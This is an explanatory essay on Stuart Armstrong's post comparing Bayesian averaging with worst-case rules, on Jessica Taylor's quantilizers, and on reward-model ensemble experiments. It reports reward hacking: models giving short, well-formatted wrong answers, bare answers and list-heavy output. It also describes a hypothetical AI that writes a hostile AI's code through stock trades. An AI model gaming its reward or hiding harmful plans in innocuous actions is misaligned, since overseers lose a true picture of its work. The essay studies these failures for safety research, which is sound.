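# "Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart": Stuart Armstrong's post and Jessica Taylor's quantilizers

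## The post, its author and the question it answers

"Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart" is a short essay about how an artificial intelligence should choose when it is unsure what is valuable. Stuart Armstrong posted it on 16 July 2021 on LessWrong, a forum that carries a lot of theoretical work on AI safety. The AI in the essay has several candidate descriptions of what its designers want and cannot tell which is right. It could average over the candidates, weighting each by its probability, or guard against whichever one rates its choice lowest. Armstrong favors averaging.

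Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher, according to the OECD's profile, *Stuart Armstrong*, and used to be a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-run risks to humanity. By 2022, Armstrong's job title was "head boffin" at the company Aligned AI, according to Daniel Filan's podcast interview that year, *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

Some years before Armstrong's essay, Jessica Taylor proposed a cautious answer to much the same problem. Taylor's best-known idea, the quantilizer, is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a stock of fairly ordinary actions, such as those a human might take. A standard agent would instead take the single best-scoring action it could find. Neither Taylor's name nor the idea appears in Armstrong's essay. Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and, according to Taylor's LessWrong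 profile, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Taylor first wrote about quantilizers in two forum posts, "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint" (28 September 2015) and "Another view of quantilizers: avoiding Goodhart's Law" (9 January 2016), both listed with their dates on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. The third piece, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", was a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). It is among the papers of the 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*, held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

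### Goodhart's law and the terms of the dispute

Armstrong and Taylor both start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure. Taylor's example is a paperclip factory. Among the factories people have seen, the number of paperclips a factory makes correlates with how useful it is to its owner. But a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably quite bad for its owner, because making the last million uses up things the owner values more. People observed the correlation among ordinary factories, and an optimiser told to raise the count will search far outside that range.

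A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The true utility function represents what the designers want, and the agent does not fully know it. The designers instead give the agent a proxy, a function that approximates the true one. In the factory, the proxy is the paperclip count. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) says that, on the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, a decision-maker ought to maximise expected utility. Goodhart's law becomes a safety problem when an agent does this with a proxy.

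Armstrong's case depends on a difference between the Goodhart problem in AI and the familiar one in management, which he describes in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). A company's owners know roughly what they mean by success but find it hard to measure, so they reward the chief executive for the share price. The executive has other interests, and the share price serves as a check. With an AI, the difficulty is defining the goal. Whatever goal the designers write down is the AI's own motivation, so it does not need to be measurable. They can therefore give the AI their best guess and an honest statement of how unsure they are about it. Giving an executive such a vague and complicated goal would only create more room for misbehaviour.

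Suppose the designers do this, and the AI ends up with two candidate utility functions, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. A bold plan scores 10 under the first candidate and −20 under the second. A timid plan scores 4 under both. The Bayesian mixture is the probability-weighted average of the candidates, so the bold plan scores 7 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) and the timid plan scores 4. An AI that maximises the mixture therefore picks the bold plan. The worst-case minimum is a plan's lowest score under any candidate, which is −20 for the bold plan and 4 for the timid one, so an AI that maximises the minimum picks the timid plan.

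The minimum is a conservative rule, meaning one that gives up expected value, here three points, to limit the damage if the proxy is wrong. Taylor's quantilizer is also conservative, but its caution comes from the set of actions it draws from, and it never compares candidate utility functions.

### The key argument

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) argues that anyone who prefers the minimum to the average needs a reason to expect the minimum to do better. Any such reason, Armstrong says, is information about what is valuable or what might go wrong, and the designers can use it to improve the average. The improved average also lets them weigh the danger against possible gains, which the minimum cannot do.

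In the example with two plans, somebody who insists on the timid plan presumably believes something that the numbers don't reflect. Perhaps −20 is far too mild a score for what the second candidate describes. Then the designers should correct it. At −60, the bold plan's average falls to 3, and the averaging AI also chooses the timid plan. Or perhaps 10% is too low a probability for the second candidate, and raising it above 20% would have the same effect. Either way, the worry is now expressed as a number, which a large enough gain can outweigh. If the bold plan offered a gain of a thousand under the first candidate, the averaging AI would take the risk, but an AI that looks only at the minimum would still choose the timid plan, however large that gain was.

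When someone objects that averaging leads to a certain problem, Armstrong asks how bad the problem is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then includes the answer in the mixture. Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven", which seems right. For now, it serves as a challenge to defenders of conservative rules to give a reason for caution that nobody could turn into a probability or a score. The post came out of a discussion with someone Armstrong thanks only as "Scott".

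### Where averaging cannot help

Armstrong makes one large exception early in the essay. If the target omits a variable that matters, Goodhart's law will cause problems however the included variables are weighted. His example is an AI whose target includes only world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities will make the AI aim for human happiness or flourishing.

Suppose two futures have the same GDP and the same number of survivors, but one is pleasant and the other wretched. Every candidate utility function built only from GDP and survival gives them the same score, and so does any weighted average of those functions, or their minimum. The exception is therefore as much a problem for the worst-case rule as for the mixture, and pessimism about the listed candidates does not protect what the list omits.

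An optimiser tends to sacrifice whatever it has not been told to preserve. Armstrong quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Russell compares this to the old story of the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The abstract of Taylor's workshop paper, which MIRI reprinted, gives a similar example, in which an AI has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that sticks to things human traders ordinarily do is less likely to cause one, even if nobody thought to list crashes among the things to avoid.

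Armstrong hopes to address the missing variables through work on what he calls model splintering. In Filan's interview, he defines this as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down, as the Newtonian idea of mass did when physicists found that the speed of light is the same for every observer. The aim is for an AI to notice such breakdowns as its knowledge and power grow, and to add variables or extend the old concepts sensibly.

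A toy case from the interview shows how this connects with averaging. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". While face and caption always agree, it makes no difference which of them the reward refers to. Then the AI gains the ability to change the captions, so face and caption can disagree. Armstrong wants the AI to then generate several candidates for what its reward might have meant. This adds a candidate that the mixture lacked, which reweighting the old ones cannot do.

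### Two earlier defences of averaging

The 2021 essay restates a position that Armstrong had defended since at least 2019. In *Defeating Goodhart*, posted in April 2019, a robot crosses a grid towards a flag and loses a point for every turn it spends elsewhere. Without further instructions, it would run over a baby on the way. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for doing so, and the robot then avoids the baby but smashes some vases, which people also valued. This is the "closest unblocked strategy" of the title, in which the AI changes its plan only enough to avoid what the patch forbids.

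Armstrong's remedy is to have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. The robot estimates from some hand-labelled objects that people care about roughly one object in six, and that crushing one of those loses 10 points. The best route then has an expected score of about −12.3, losing nine points for time and 3.3 for running over two objects of unknown value. People tend to be overconfident about such estimates, and Armstrong lets the robot learn this too. Suppose that in hindsight they value one object in three, but they first tell the robot one in twelve. They raise the estimate to one in nine after the robot breaks too much, then to one in six after being told that they always guess low, and stop there. The robot infers from the direction of these revisions that it should use one in three, and will then risk crushing only one object. If it learned that people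 valued even more of the objects, it would take the longest and safest route.

All of that caution follows from an ordinary expected-value calculation, without any instruction to assume the worst. The example is an easy case, though, because the designers' error concerns a single proportion and the robot can extrapolate from a track record of such errors. Armstrong concedes that some human uncertainty may be impossible to build into the AI's model because people cannot yet imagine that kind of uncertainty.

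In the comments, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, pointed to an earlier post in which Taylor had considered several ways for an AI to represent humans' uncertainty about their own utility function. By Dai's account, Taylor had concluded that none of them would make the AI corrigible, that is, willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Armstrong, who had read the post, replied that he wanted an AI that "doesn't behave too badly" and whose uncertainty is wide enough to include a decent utility function among its candidates. He was not aiming for corrigibility. Dai objected that an AI which never resolves its uncertainty might waste enormous resources on values that people could have had but don't. Armstrong was prepared to accept that known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising a wrong candidate, a position fairly close to that of someone defending conservative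 rules.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, published that December, goes further and argues that some behaviour that looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law is not one. He describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One reward function gives a point for every turn in the left square, the other a point for every turn in the right square, and the robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% respectively. Its best policy under this mixture is to go left and stay there for ever. This feels wrong, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the second function irrelevant.

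Armstrong asks what someone who cared only about the right square would have wanted before knowing which function was more likely. If the robot commits to the more likely function, that person has an even chance of having it in the right square permanently, which averages half a point per turn. If the robot splits its time equally between the squares, the average is less than half a point, because the robot earns nothing for anyone while it crosses the middle. So before seeing the probabilities, that person should endorse committing to the more likely function, and can complain only after seeing them.

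If the policy still looks alarming, Armstrong thinks this is because people know things about their real values that the example leaves out. One of these is diminishing returns. If each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and there is some discounting of the future, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. Another is how far the candidate functions conflict. If an added square scores 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second, the robot settles there, for an average of 0.6 a turn against 0.501 in the left square. If the added square scores 1.5 and −0.1 instead, the average is about 0.7 and the robot still settles there, actively harming whatever the second function rewards. A robot following a worst-case rule would never settle on such a square, because it can keep both functions at zero by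 standing still in the middle.

Armstrong ends with four conditions under which people "shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects". First, the AI must use the whole mixture of candidate functions, not just the most likely one. Second, the designers must put the candidates on a common scale, or a function that happens to reach huge values will dominate the average. Third, they must build in any diminishing returns. Fourth, the ideal function must be among the candidates, with no penalty on its probability. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that this applies only to an agent that cannot learn more about the true reward. If it can learn more, doing so is almost always better than settling on the current average. Armstrong agreed. Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, written in reply to the April post, disputes the broader claim that Bayesian uncertainty defeats Goodhart's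 law.

Armstrong thought the condition about the ideal function was the hardest of the four to meet. Any preference for simple hypotheses counts against the ideal function, because what people want is complicated and the proxies that resemble it are simple. In the extreme case, the ideal function is missing from the list, as it is for the AI that knows only about GDP and survival.

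## Averaging utility functions or taking the worst case

For most of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong sets aside the problem of missing variables and assumes that the designers have listed every variable that matters. The AI still does not know which of the listed variables people care about. Armstrong builds a small model to compare averaging with the worst-case rule in this situation.

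### Three kinds of variable

Armstrong sorts the variables into three sets. V1 holds variables that may be valuable, where more of one makes up for less of another. V2 holds variables that may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. V3 holds variables, such as suffering, that may be disastrous if they go negative. One variable can belong to two sets. Happiness might be valuable in the ordinary range and disastrous below some critical level, so the designers can enter it in V1 and its distance above the critical level in V3. If they want a variable to stay between two limits, they can enter its distance from each limit in V2 or V3.

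V1 contains N1 variables, of which only n1 really count. V2 and V3 have their own numbers, N2 and n2, N3 and n3. The AI knows all six numbers but not which variables count. A selection is one complete guess: n1 variables from V1, n2 from V2 and n3 from V3. The utility of an outcome under that guess is

(sum of the selected V1 variables) × (1 if every selected V2 variable is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the selected V3 variables).

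Because of the multiplication, losing one necessary thing wipes out all the V1 value. This makes sense only while the V1 sum is positive, since if it is negative, losing something necessary would improve the score. The V3 penalty is subtracted separately and grows very fast. It is 1 for a variable at 0, about 148 at −5, and about 22,000 at −10. As a reader pointed out in the comments, the post prints the wrong subscripts in the middle factor, which should run over the selected V2 variables.

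### The weights in the average and the minimum

The Bayesian mixture U is the average of this utility over all possible selections, each equally likely. Each V1 variable is in n1/N1 of the selections, so it adds n1/N1 times its value to U as long as every V2 variable is positive. Each V3 variable is in n3/N3 of the selections and contributes −(n3/N3)e^(−v3).

If one V2 variable goes negative, the selections that include it lose all their V1 value and the others keep theirs. A fraction n2/N2 of the selections include it, so U keeps 1 − n2/N2 of its V1 value. Later in the post, Armstrong gives this factor as 1 − n3/N3, which must be a slip, because the factor doesn't depend on the V3 counts.

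The worst-case minimum μ is the lowest utility that any selection gives the outcome. If all the V2 variables are positive, μ is the sum of the n1 smallest V1 variables minus the n3 largest V3 penalties. If any V2 variable is negative, at least one selection includes it, so μ no longer includes the V1 value. An agent that maximises μ therefore behaves as if it were certain that every V2 variable was necessary (n2 = N2).

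### A careful act and a bold act

In one example, two of four V1 variables count, along with one of ten V2 variables and one of five V3 variables. All the V3 variables stay at 0, so every selection includes a penalty of 1.

A careful act sets each V1 variable to 1 and keeps all of V2 positive. Every selection then gives 2 − 1 = 1, so U and μ are both 1. A bold act sets each V1 variable to 10 but makes one V2 variable negative. In nine selections out of ten, that variable is not the necessary one, and the utility is 20 − 1 = 19. In the tenth, the V1 value is zero and the utility is −1. U is therefore 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 1 = 17, while μ is −1. An agent that maximises U chooses the bold act, and one that maximises μ chooses the careful act.

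If the bold act sets each V1 variable to x, U is 0.9 × 2x − 1, which exceeds 1 once x is above about 1.11. So for a gain of about 11% in ordinary value, an agent maximising U would accept a 10% risk of losing something necessary. If the V1 variables rise more than tenfold, it will make nine of the ten V2 variables negative, with a 90% chance that the necessary one is among them. If that one is the existence of conscious minds, this looks reckless to me. It happens because U rises linearly with V1 value, without limit, so a large enough gain outweighs any risk short of certainty. Armstrong's remedy would presumably be the diminishing returns he recommended in 2019. The agent maximising μ has the opposite fault and would refuse the bold act whatever the gain.

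### Armstrong's case against the minimum

Armstrong mainly objects that μ contains no information about trade-offs. In his extreme example, one of 10^24 V2 variables is necessary. (Plain-text copies of the post print 1024, but Armstrong's "trillion trillion" shows that he means 10^24.) U loses a trillion-trillionth of its V1 value if one of these variables goes negative, yet an agent maximising μ would give up any amount of V1 value to prevent that.

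The problem is worse if one V2 variable is already negative. Suppose the bold act has happened, and the agent can now attempt a repair that has a one-in-a-million chance of success and would cut every V1 variable from 10 to 0.01. U would fall from 17 to about −0.98. But μ is already −1 and the V1 value contributes nothing to it, so by its own measure the agent loses nothing by trying. A successful repair would raise μ to −0.98, and even a millionth of that improvement is better than none, so the agent attempts the repair. Since the V1 variables could have started at any value, there is no limit to how much value the agent might destroy this way.

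The minimum also does badly within V1. Suppose one act sets the four variables to 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another sets them all to 1. Only two of the variables count, and only one of the six possible pairs consists of both zeros. U is 9 for the uneven act and 1 for the even one, but μ is −1 for the uneven act and 1 for the even one, so an agent maximising μ chooses the even act and gives up a five-in-six chance of a much better result. Armstrong replies to anyone who approves of this caution that V1 is by definition the set where gains and losses offset each other. Anyone who thinks low values are especially bad should put the variable in V2 or V3 as well.

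The two rules differ less for V3. In the example, the penalty for a single variable at −5 is 148 under μ and a fifth of that, about 30, under U. Because the penalty is exponential, it reaches 148 under U as well once the variable falls by a further 1.6, so both agents will work hard to avoid very negative values.

Taking the minimum can also leave an agent with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case with two responses, each of which gets 0 from at least one of the candidate reward functions. The minimum is 0 for both, so the agent cannot use it to find the good one.

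Armstrong concedes that the comparison is a bit unfair. He put some effort into designing each selection's utility for averaging, then simply took the lowest of the results as μ. A defender of the minimum could design better functions to minimise over that already include sensible trade-offs. Armstrong thinks this would look a lot like building U, in line with his key argument. Given his concession, I think the examples count only against this particular minimum. A softer one would avoid the worst of them.

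### Wrong counts and wrong categories

The designers will make mistakes when they fill in such a model, and Armstrong claims that some mistakes are much worse than others. Putting a variable in the wrong set can be as bad as forgetting it. If V2 is missing something necessary, an agent may sacrifice it for a 1% gain in V1 and reduce the true V1 value to zero. If V3 is missing a variable, the agent may push that variable to −10 and incur a penalty of thousands that its calculation left out.

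Getting the counts wrong usually does less harm. Suppose two of the ten V2 variables are necessary, but the AI believes only one is. Making one of the ten negative actually reduces the V1 value by 20%, so the AI should require the V1 variables to rise by 25% in return, but it will accept 11%. It therefore makes the wrong choice only when the rise on offer is between 11% and 25%. Armstrong adds that errors are similarly tolerable if the designers replace the counts with a probability for each possible subset, provided they leave out nothing that belongs there.

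This holds only if the counts are roughly right. If all ten V2 variables are necessary and the AI believes that only one is, it will accept an 11% gain and be certain to lose everything. A large enough error in n2 does as much damage as getting the category wrong.

### Experiments with several reward models

Developers of language models face a version of this choice. They commonly train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer, and then optimise the language model for a high score. The reward model is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. A common precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores by taking either the mean, as in U, or the minimum, as in μ. The analogy is loose, because the reward models usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting points. Their scores for an answer differ,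 but nobody has sorted the qualities they score into valuable, necessary and disastrous.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that taking the minimum of several reward models' scores prevented overoptimization more reliably than taking the mean. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true utility, and trained five much smaller models on its labels for pairs of answers. The smaller models had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer that scored best under each rule. Both the mean and the minimum improved on a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with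 noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean from more and more answers eventually lowered the true score, but choosing by the minimum did not. When the researchers instead trained the language model with reinforcement learning, the minimum reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and found, by contrast, that taking the mean usually worked better than taking the minimum. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them build ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, which have less in common than models that share their pretraining. They used a larger reward model to judge the results. In the summarisation test, the language model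 wrote 64 summaries of a Reddit post and the ensemble picked one. With the largest reward models and separate pretraining, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90.0% of the time under the mean and 88.3% under the minimum, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. For helpful dialogue, with 32 answers to pick from, the figures were 81.6% for the mean, 79.2% for the minimum and 77.9% for a single model. The minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries with the smallest reward models, 72.7% to 72.1%, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger issue there.

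That suggestion would also fit the results with noisy labels. If each model makes large errors of its own, one score that is far too high can give a bad answer the highest average, and taking the minimum prevents this. If the models are fairly accurate, taking the minimum mostly throws away information. I would not put much weight on the exact margins, because they are only a point or two in most of these comparisons and the judge in the second study was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging.

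*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) found no clear difference between using the mean and using the minimum. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer on 10.8% of the problems, and selecting by the mean score did so on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. The model that wrote the answers was tiny and solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is weak evidence about larger systems.

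Neither rule helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments, about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the mean of five reward models, roughly half of the answers were lists, because the models had all come to associate lists with quality. Taking the minimum would not have removed this shared preference. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone. If all the models overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer really were that much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), averaging the judgements of four different language models made training smoother, but with longer training the average score kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

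There are also rules between the mean and the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper, derive both from one formula:

adjusted score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β)).

The formula describes an imaginary adversary who can shift probability towards the candidates with low scores but incurs a penalty for doing so, scaled by β. The result approaches the mean as β grows, because the penalty discourages any shift, and approaches the minimum as β falls to zero. The bold act from Armstrong's model, which has a 90% chance of scoring 19 and a 10% chance of scoring −1, gets an adjusted score of 14.1 at β = 10, 1.3 at β = 1 and 0.15 at β = 0.5. The careful act scores 1 at every β, so the agent switches to it when β falls below about 0.87. By this account, the minimum suits a designer who thinks the reward model could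 be arbitrarily wrong.

Researchers still use both the average and the worst case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bases its method on a minimum over an ensemble. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes its main comparisons with the mean and with a mean penalized for disagreement, and uses the minimum as an extra check.

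### When the rewards measure different things

Some recent experiments combine rewards for different qualities of an answer, which is closer to Armstrong's V1 and V2. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equal rewards for being correct, using the right format and keeping to length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Shifting weight during training towards whichever reward was lagging largely fixed this. On three sets of test problems, average accuracy for one model was 60.7% with shifting weights and 37.5% with fixed ones. Favouring the lagging reward is a step towards the worst-case rule, although here it works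 on averages over many answers.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They combined the two by taking either the average or the minimum. Trained on correctness alone, the model solved 63.4% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Adding the brevity reward cut this to 22.0% with the average and 21.9% with the minimum, and in both cases the model ended up giving bare answers of about nine tokens. The minimum's failure is surprising, since it rewards only answers that are both short and correct. Probably the model's usual solutions, at around 500 tokens, were too long to be rewarded, so the early rewards went to lucky guesses.

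The method that worked rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. A wrong answer scored 0, a correct long one a half, and a correct short one 1. The model solved 58.1% of the problems, and its solutions were much shorter than when only correctness was rewarded. In Armstrong's terms, this moves correctness from V1 to V2, where it multiplies the rest. Changing the weights instead was unreliable. In another test, where the second reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, a 10% weight on that reward did little harm to the 4-billion-parameter model but ruined a smaller one. These results somewhat support Armstrong's view that categories matter more than counts, though the rewards were simple rules with known meanings, and the method assumes that one of them deserves priority over the others.

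## Taylor's quantilizer and its guarantee

Taylor's quantilizer needs only one proxy and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability and which the designers believe to be fairly safe. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by probability under γ. At q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

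### The cost bound

Suppose there are 100 actions and γ gives each of them a probability of 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards 90 of them and gives each of the other ten a probability of 10%. No action has become more than ten times as likely as it was under γ. In general, if P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

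expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of γ.

The designers can use this guarantee without knowing anything about c. One of MIRI's examples is an AI that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness. If this plan has a one-in-a-billion chance under γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 adopts it with probability at most one in a hundred million, however high its proxy score. The same cap applies to building a second, maximising AI and handing it the task. MIRI discusses this case because it is a standard objection to agents that accept any action above a fixed score, since building a maximiser could be a good way to reach that score.

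Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee gets more proxy utility. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, it will break the bound if the proxy's errors all fall on that action. So a rule that respects the bound for every possible pattern of errors has to keep every action under this cap. A quantilizer gets the most proxy utility possible under the cap, because it gives the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

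### A proxy that is accurate on average

In the 2016 post, Taylor derives the rule again from Goodhart's law. The agent has a proxy g for the true utility function f, and the designers know only that g is off by at most k on average over actions drawn from γ. An adversary chooses f to make the agent do as badly as possible within that limit. The adversary knows the probability the agent gives each action, but not which action the agent will draw.

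Making f higher than g anywhere would only help the agent, so the adversary spends the whole allowance on hidden cost. The best place to put it is on an action whose probability the agent has raised the most. A quantilizer raises probabilities by a factor of at most 1/q, so its expected hidden cost is at most k/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes out the resulting guarantee:

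expected true utility ≥ (mean g over the top fraction q) − k/q.

No other rule guarantees more than a quantilizer with the best choice of q. If that guarantee is not positive, the agent does nothing, which has a utility of zero.

Suppose the 100 equally likely actions have proxy scores from 1 to 100, and k = 1. The proxy g could overrate the top action by 100 and be exactly right about the other 99, and the average error would still be 1. An agent that always takes the top action is therefore guaranteed a true value of only 0.

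| Agent picks from | Mean g | k/q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best action only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| the top 10 | 95.5 | 10 | 85.5 |
| the top 14 | 93.5 | 7.14 | 86.36 |
| the top 20 | 90.5 | 5 | 85.5 |
| all 100 (imitating γ) | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |

The guarantee is highest with 14 actions. Adding another action raises the guarantee as long as its proxy score is higher than the guarantee so far. The top 13 actions guarantee about 86.3, so adding the 14th, which scores 87, raises the guarantee, but adding the 15th, which scores 86, lowers it. If g is accurate for every action, the agent loses 6.5 points by not taking the best one, a fairly small loss for the protection it gets.

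The agent should be more cautious when the proxy is less accurate. At k = 10, its best choice is to pick from the top 45, which guarantees about 55.8. At k = 50, its best choice is to imitate γ, which guarantees 0.5. Once k exceeds 50.5, it should do nothing.

### Which errors to expect

Carey lets the proxy underrate actions as well as overrate them. He requires only that its average overrating under γ, minus its average underrating, be at most k. The best rule then depends on how large the errors can be in each direction.

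Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden errors can only be harmful, as in Taylor's setting. It remains the best choice if the proxy can also underrate actions by up to c, but the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because hidden benefits in some actions can offset larger hidden harms in others. In the hundred-action example, setting c = 1 lowers the best guarantee from 86.36 to 81.5 and widens the selection to the top 20. At c = 10, the agent should pick from the top 47, for a guarantee of about 63.6, and once c reaches 49, it should imitate γ.

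Optimising can give a better guarantee if the proxy can overrate actions only by a limited amount but can underrate them by any amount. Suppose it overrates no action by more than 20. Always taking the highest-scoring action then guarantees 80. Picking from the top 14 guarantees only 73.5, because all 14 might be overrated by 20 while underrated actions among the other 86 keep the average error within k. Imitation still guarantees 49.5, so it would be better than optimising only if the limit on overrating exceeded 50.5.

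When errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating γ has any guarantee. Any other rule takes some actions more often than γ does and others less often. An adversary can assign an enormous loss to an action the rule takes more often and an enormous benefit to one it takes less often, so that the two cancel out under γ but leave a large expected loss under the rule.

Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues that this last case best describes a fully general, autonomous AI, since even ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Imitating people would be safe in theory, but it would mainly produce faster human reasoning, not better. For a narrower task, quantilizing makes sense if doing somewhat better than a human is good enough and three other conditions hold. The designers must have expressed everything important in either the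 proxy or the demonstrations, the AI must not make large, unnoticed benefits rarer, and the proxy score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. Carey left open whether any important task meets these conditions.

He also warns against a common compromise, in which an agent maximises a weighted sum of the proxy and a reward for resembling the demonstrations. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action. When there are very many possible actions, each has very little probability under γ, so a huge error in that one action would barely change the average.

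### Choosing q and γ

In a 2017 post, Armstrong described two ways to get q wrong. The quantilizer lets in too many mediocre actions if q is too large, and may be left with only actions that have a high hidden cost if q is too small. He suggested choosing instead among actions whose proxy score is within some percentage of the maximum, which makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. If the only way to score well on the proxy is to incur a high hidden cost, no value of q helps, and the designers need a better proxy.

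The bound is relative to γ, so it is weak if γ is dangerous. Taylor raised a less obvious version of this problem. Because of butterfly effects, ordinary actions might often turn out very good or very bad, and a superintelligent agent could perhaps predict which. People's actions would then have high expected costs and high expected benefits, which roughly cancel. A quantilizer might keep most of the costs and lose the benefits.

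A language model trained on human text is a rough substitute for a distribution of normal human actions, which nobody can write down explicitly. Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers asking such a model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and keeping one that ranks highly. Jermyn doubts that this gains much. One sample is about as safe and as useful as a random well-meaning person. Selecting harder makes unusual answers more likely, including ones in which the model simulates a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human scientist. It also takes more samples, about a thousand to find an answer in the top thousandth. One reader replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than optimisers, not safer than the model they sample from. That seems right, but it means the designers still have to rely on the model being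 safe.

### Repeated choices

The guarantee weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes every decision separately. In Taylor's example, the agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and gaining that much utility, and γ is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game at q = 1/8 always names two numbers above 0.875. γ produces such a pair once in 64 times, so if all the hidden cost lies in these pairs, the agent incurs 64 times the expected cost of γ. If it instead ranks pairs by their total and picks from the top eighth, the factor is only 8. With ten separate decisions at q = 0.1, the factor could reach ten billion.

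This would not matter if the total cost were the sum of each decision's cost, because the factor would then stay at 1/q. Taylor illustrates the risk of assuming this with an AI that buys or sells one share of stock every minute. Under γ, each option has a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could write a hostile AI's code through its trades, even though it never makes any single trade more than twice as likely as γ does. Ranking whole sequences of trades would keep the original bound, but an agent usually can't search through every possible sequence.

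### Early experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks whose proxies an agent could exploit. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the true utility was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations, respectively. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the demonstrations in the top fraction q by proxy score. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

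The maximising agents got high proxy scores and low true ones. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks. But plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in the car and pinball tasks, and a quantilizer (q = 0.01) clearly beat it only in the hopping task. This doesn't match the theory very well, because quantilizing should have had its best chance in pinball, the one task where hidden errors could only be harmful. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, though, and five runs per method on small tasks can't settle much.

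### Staying close to a base policy

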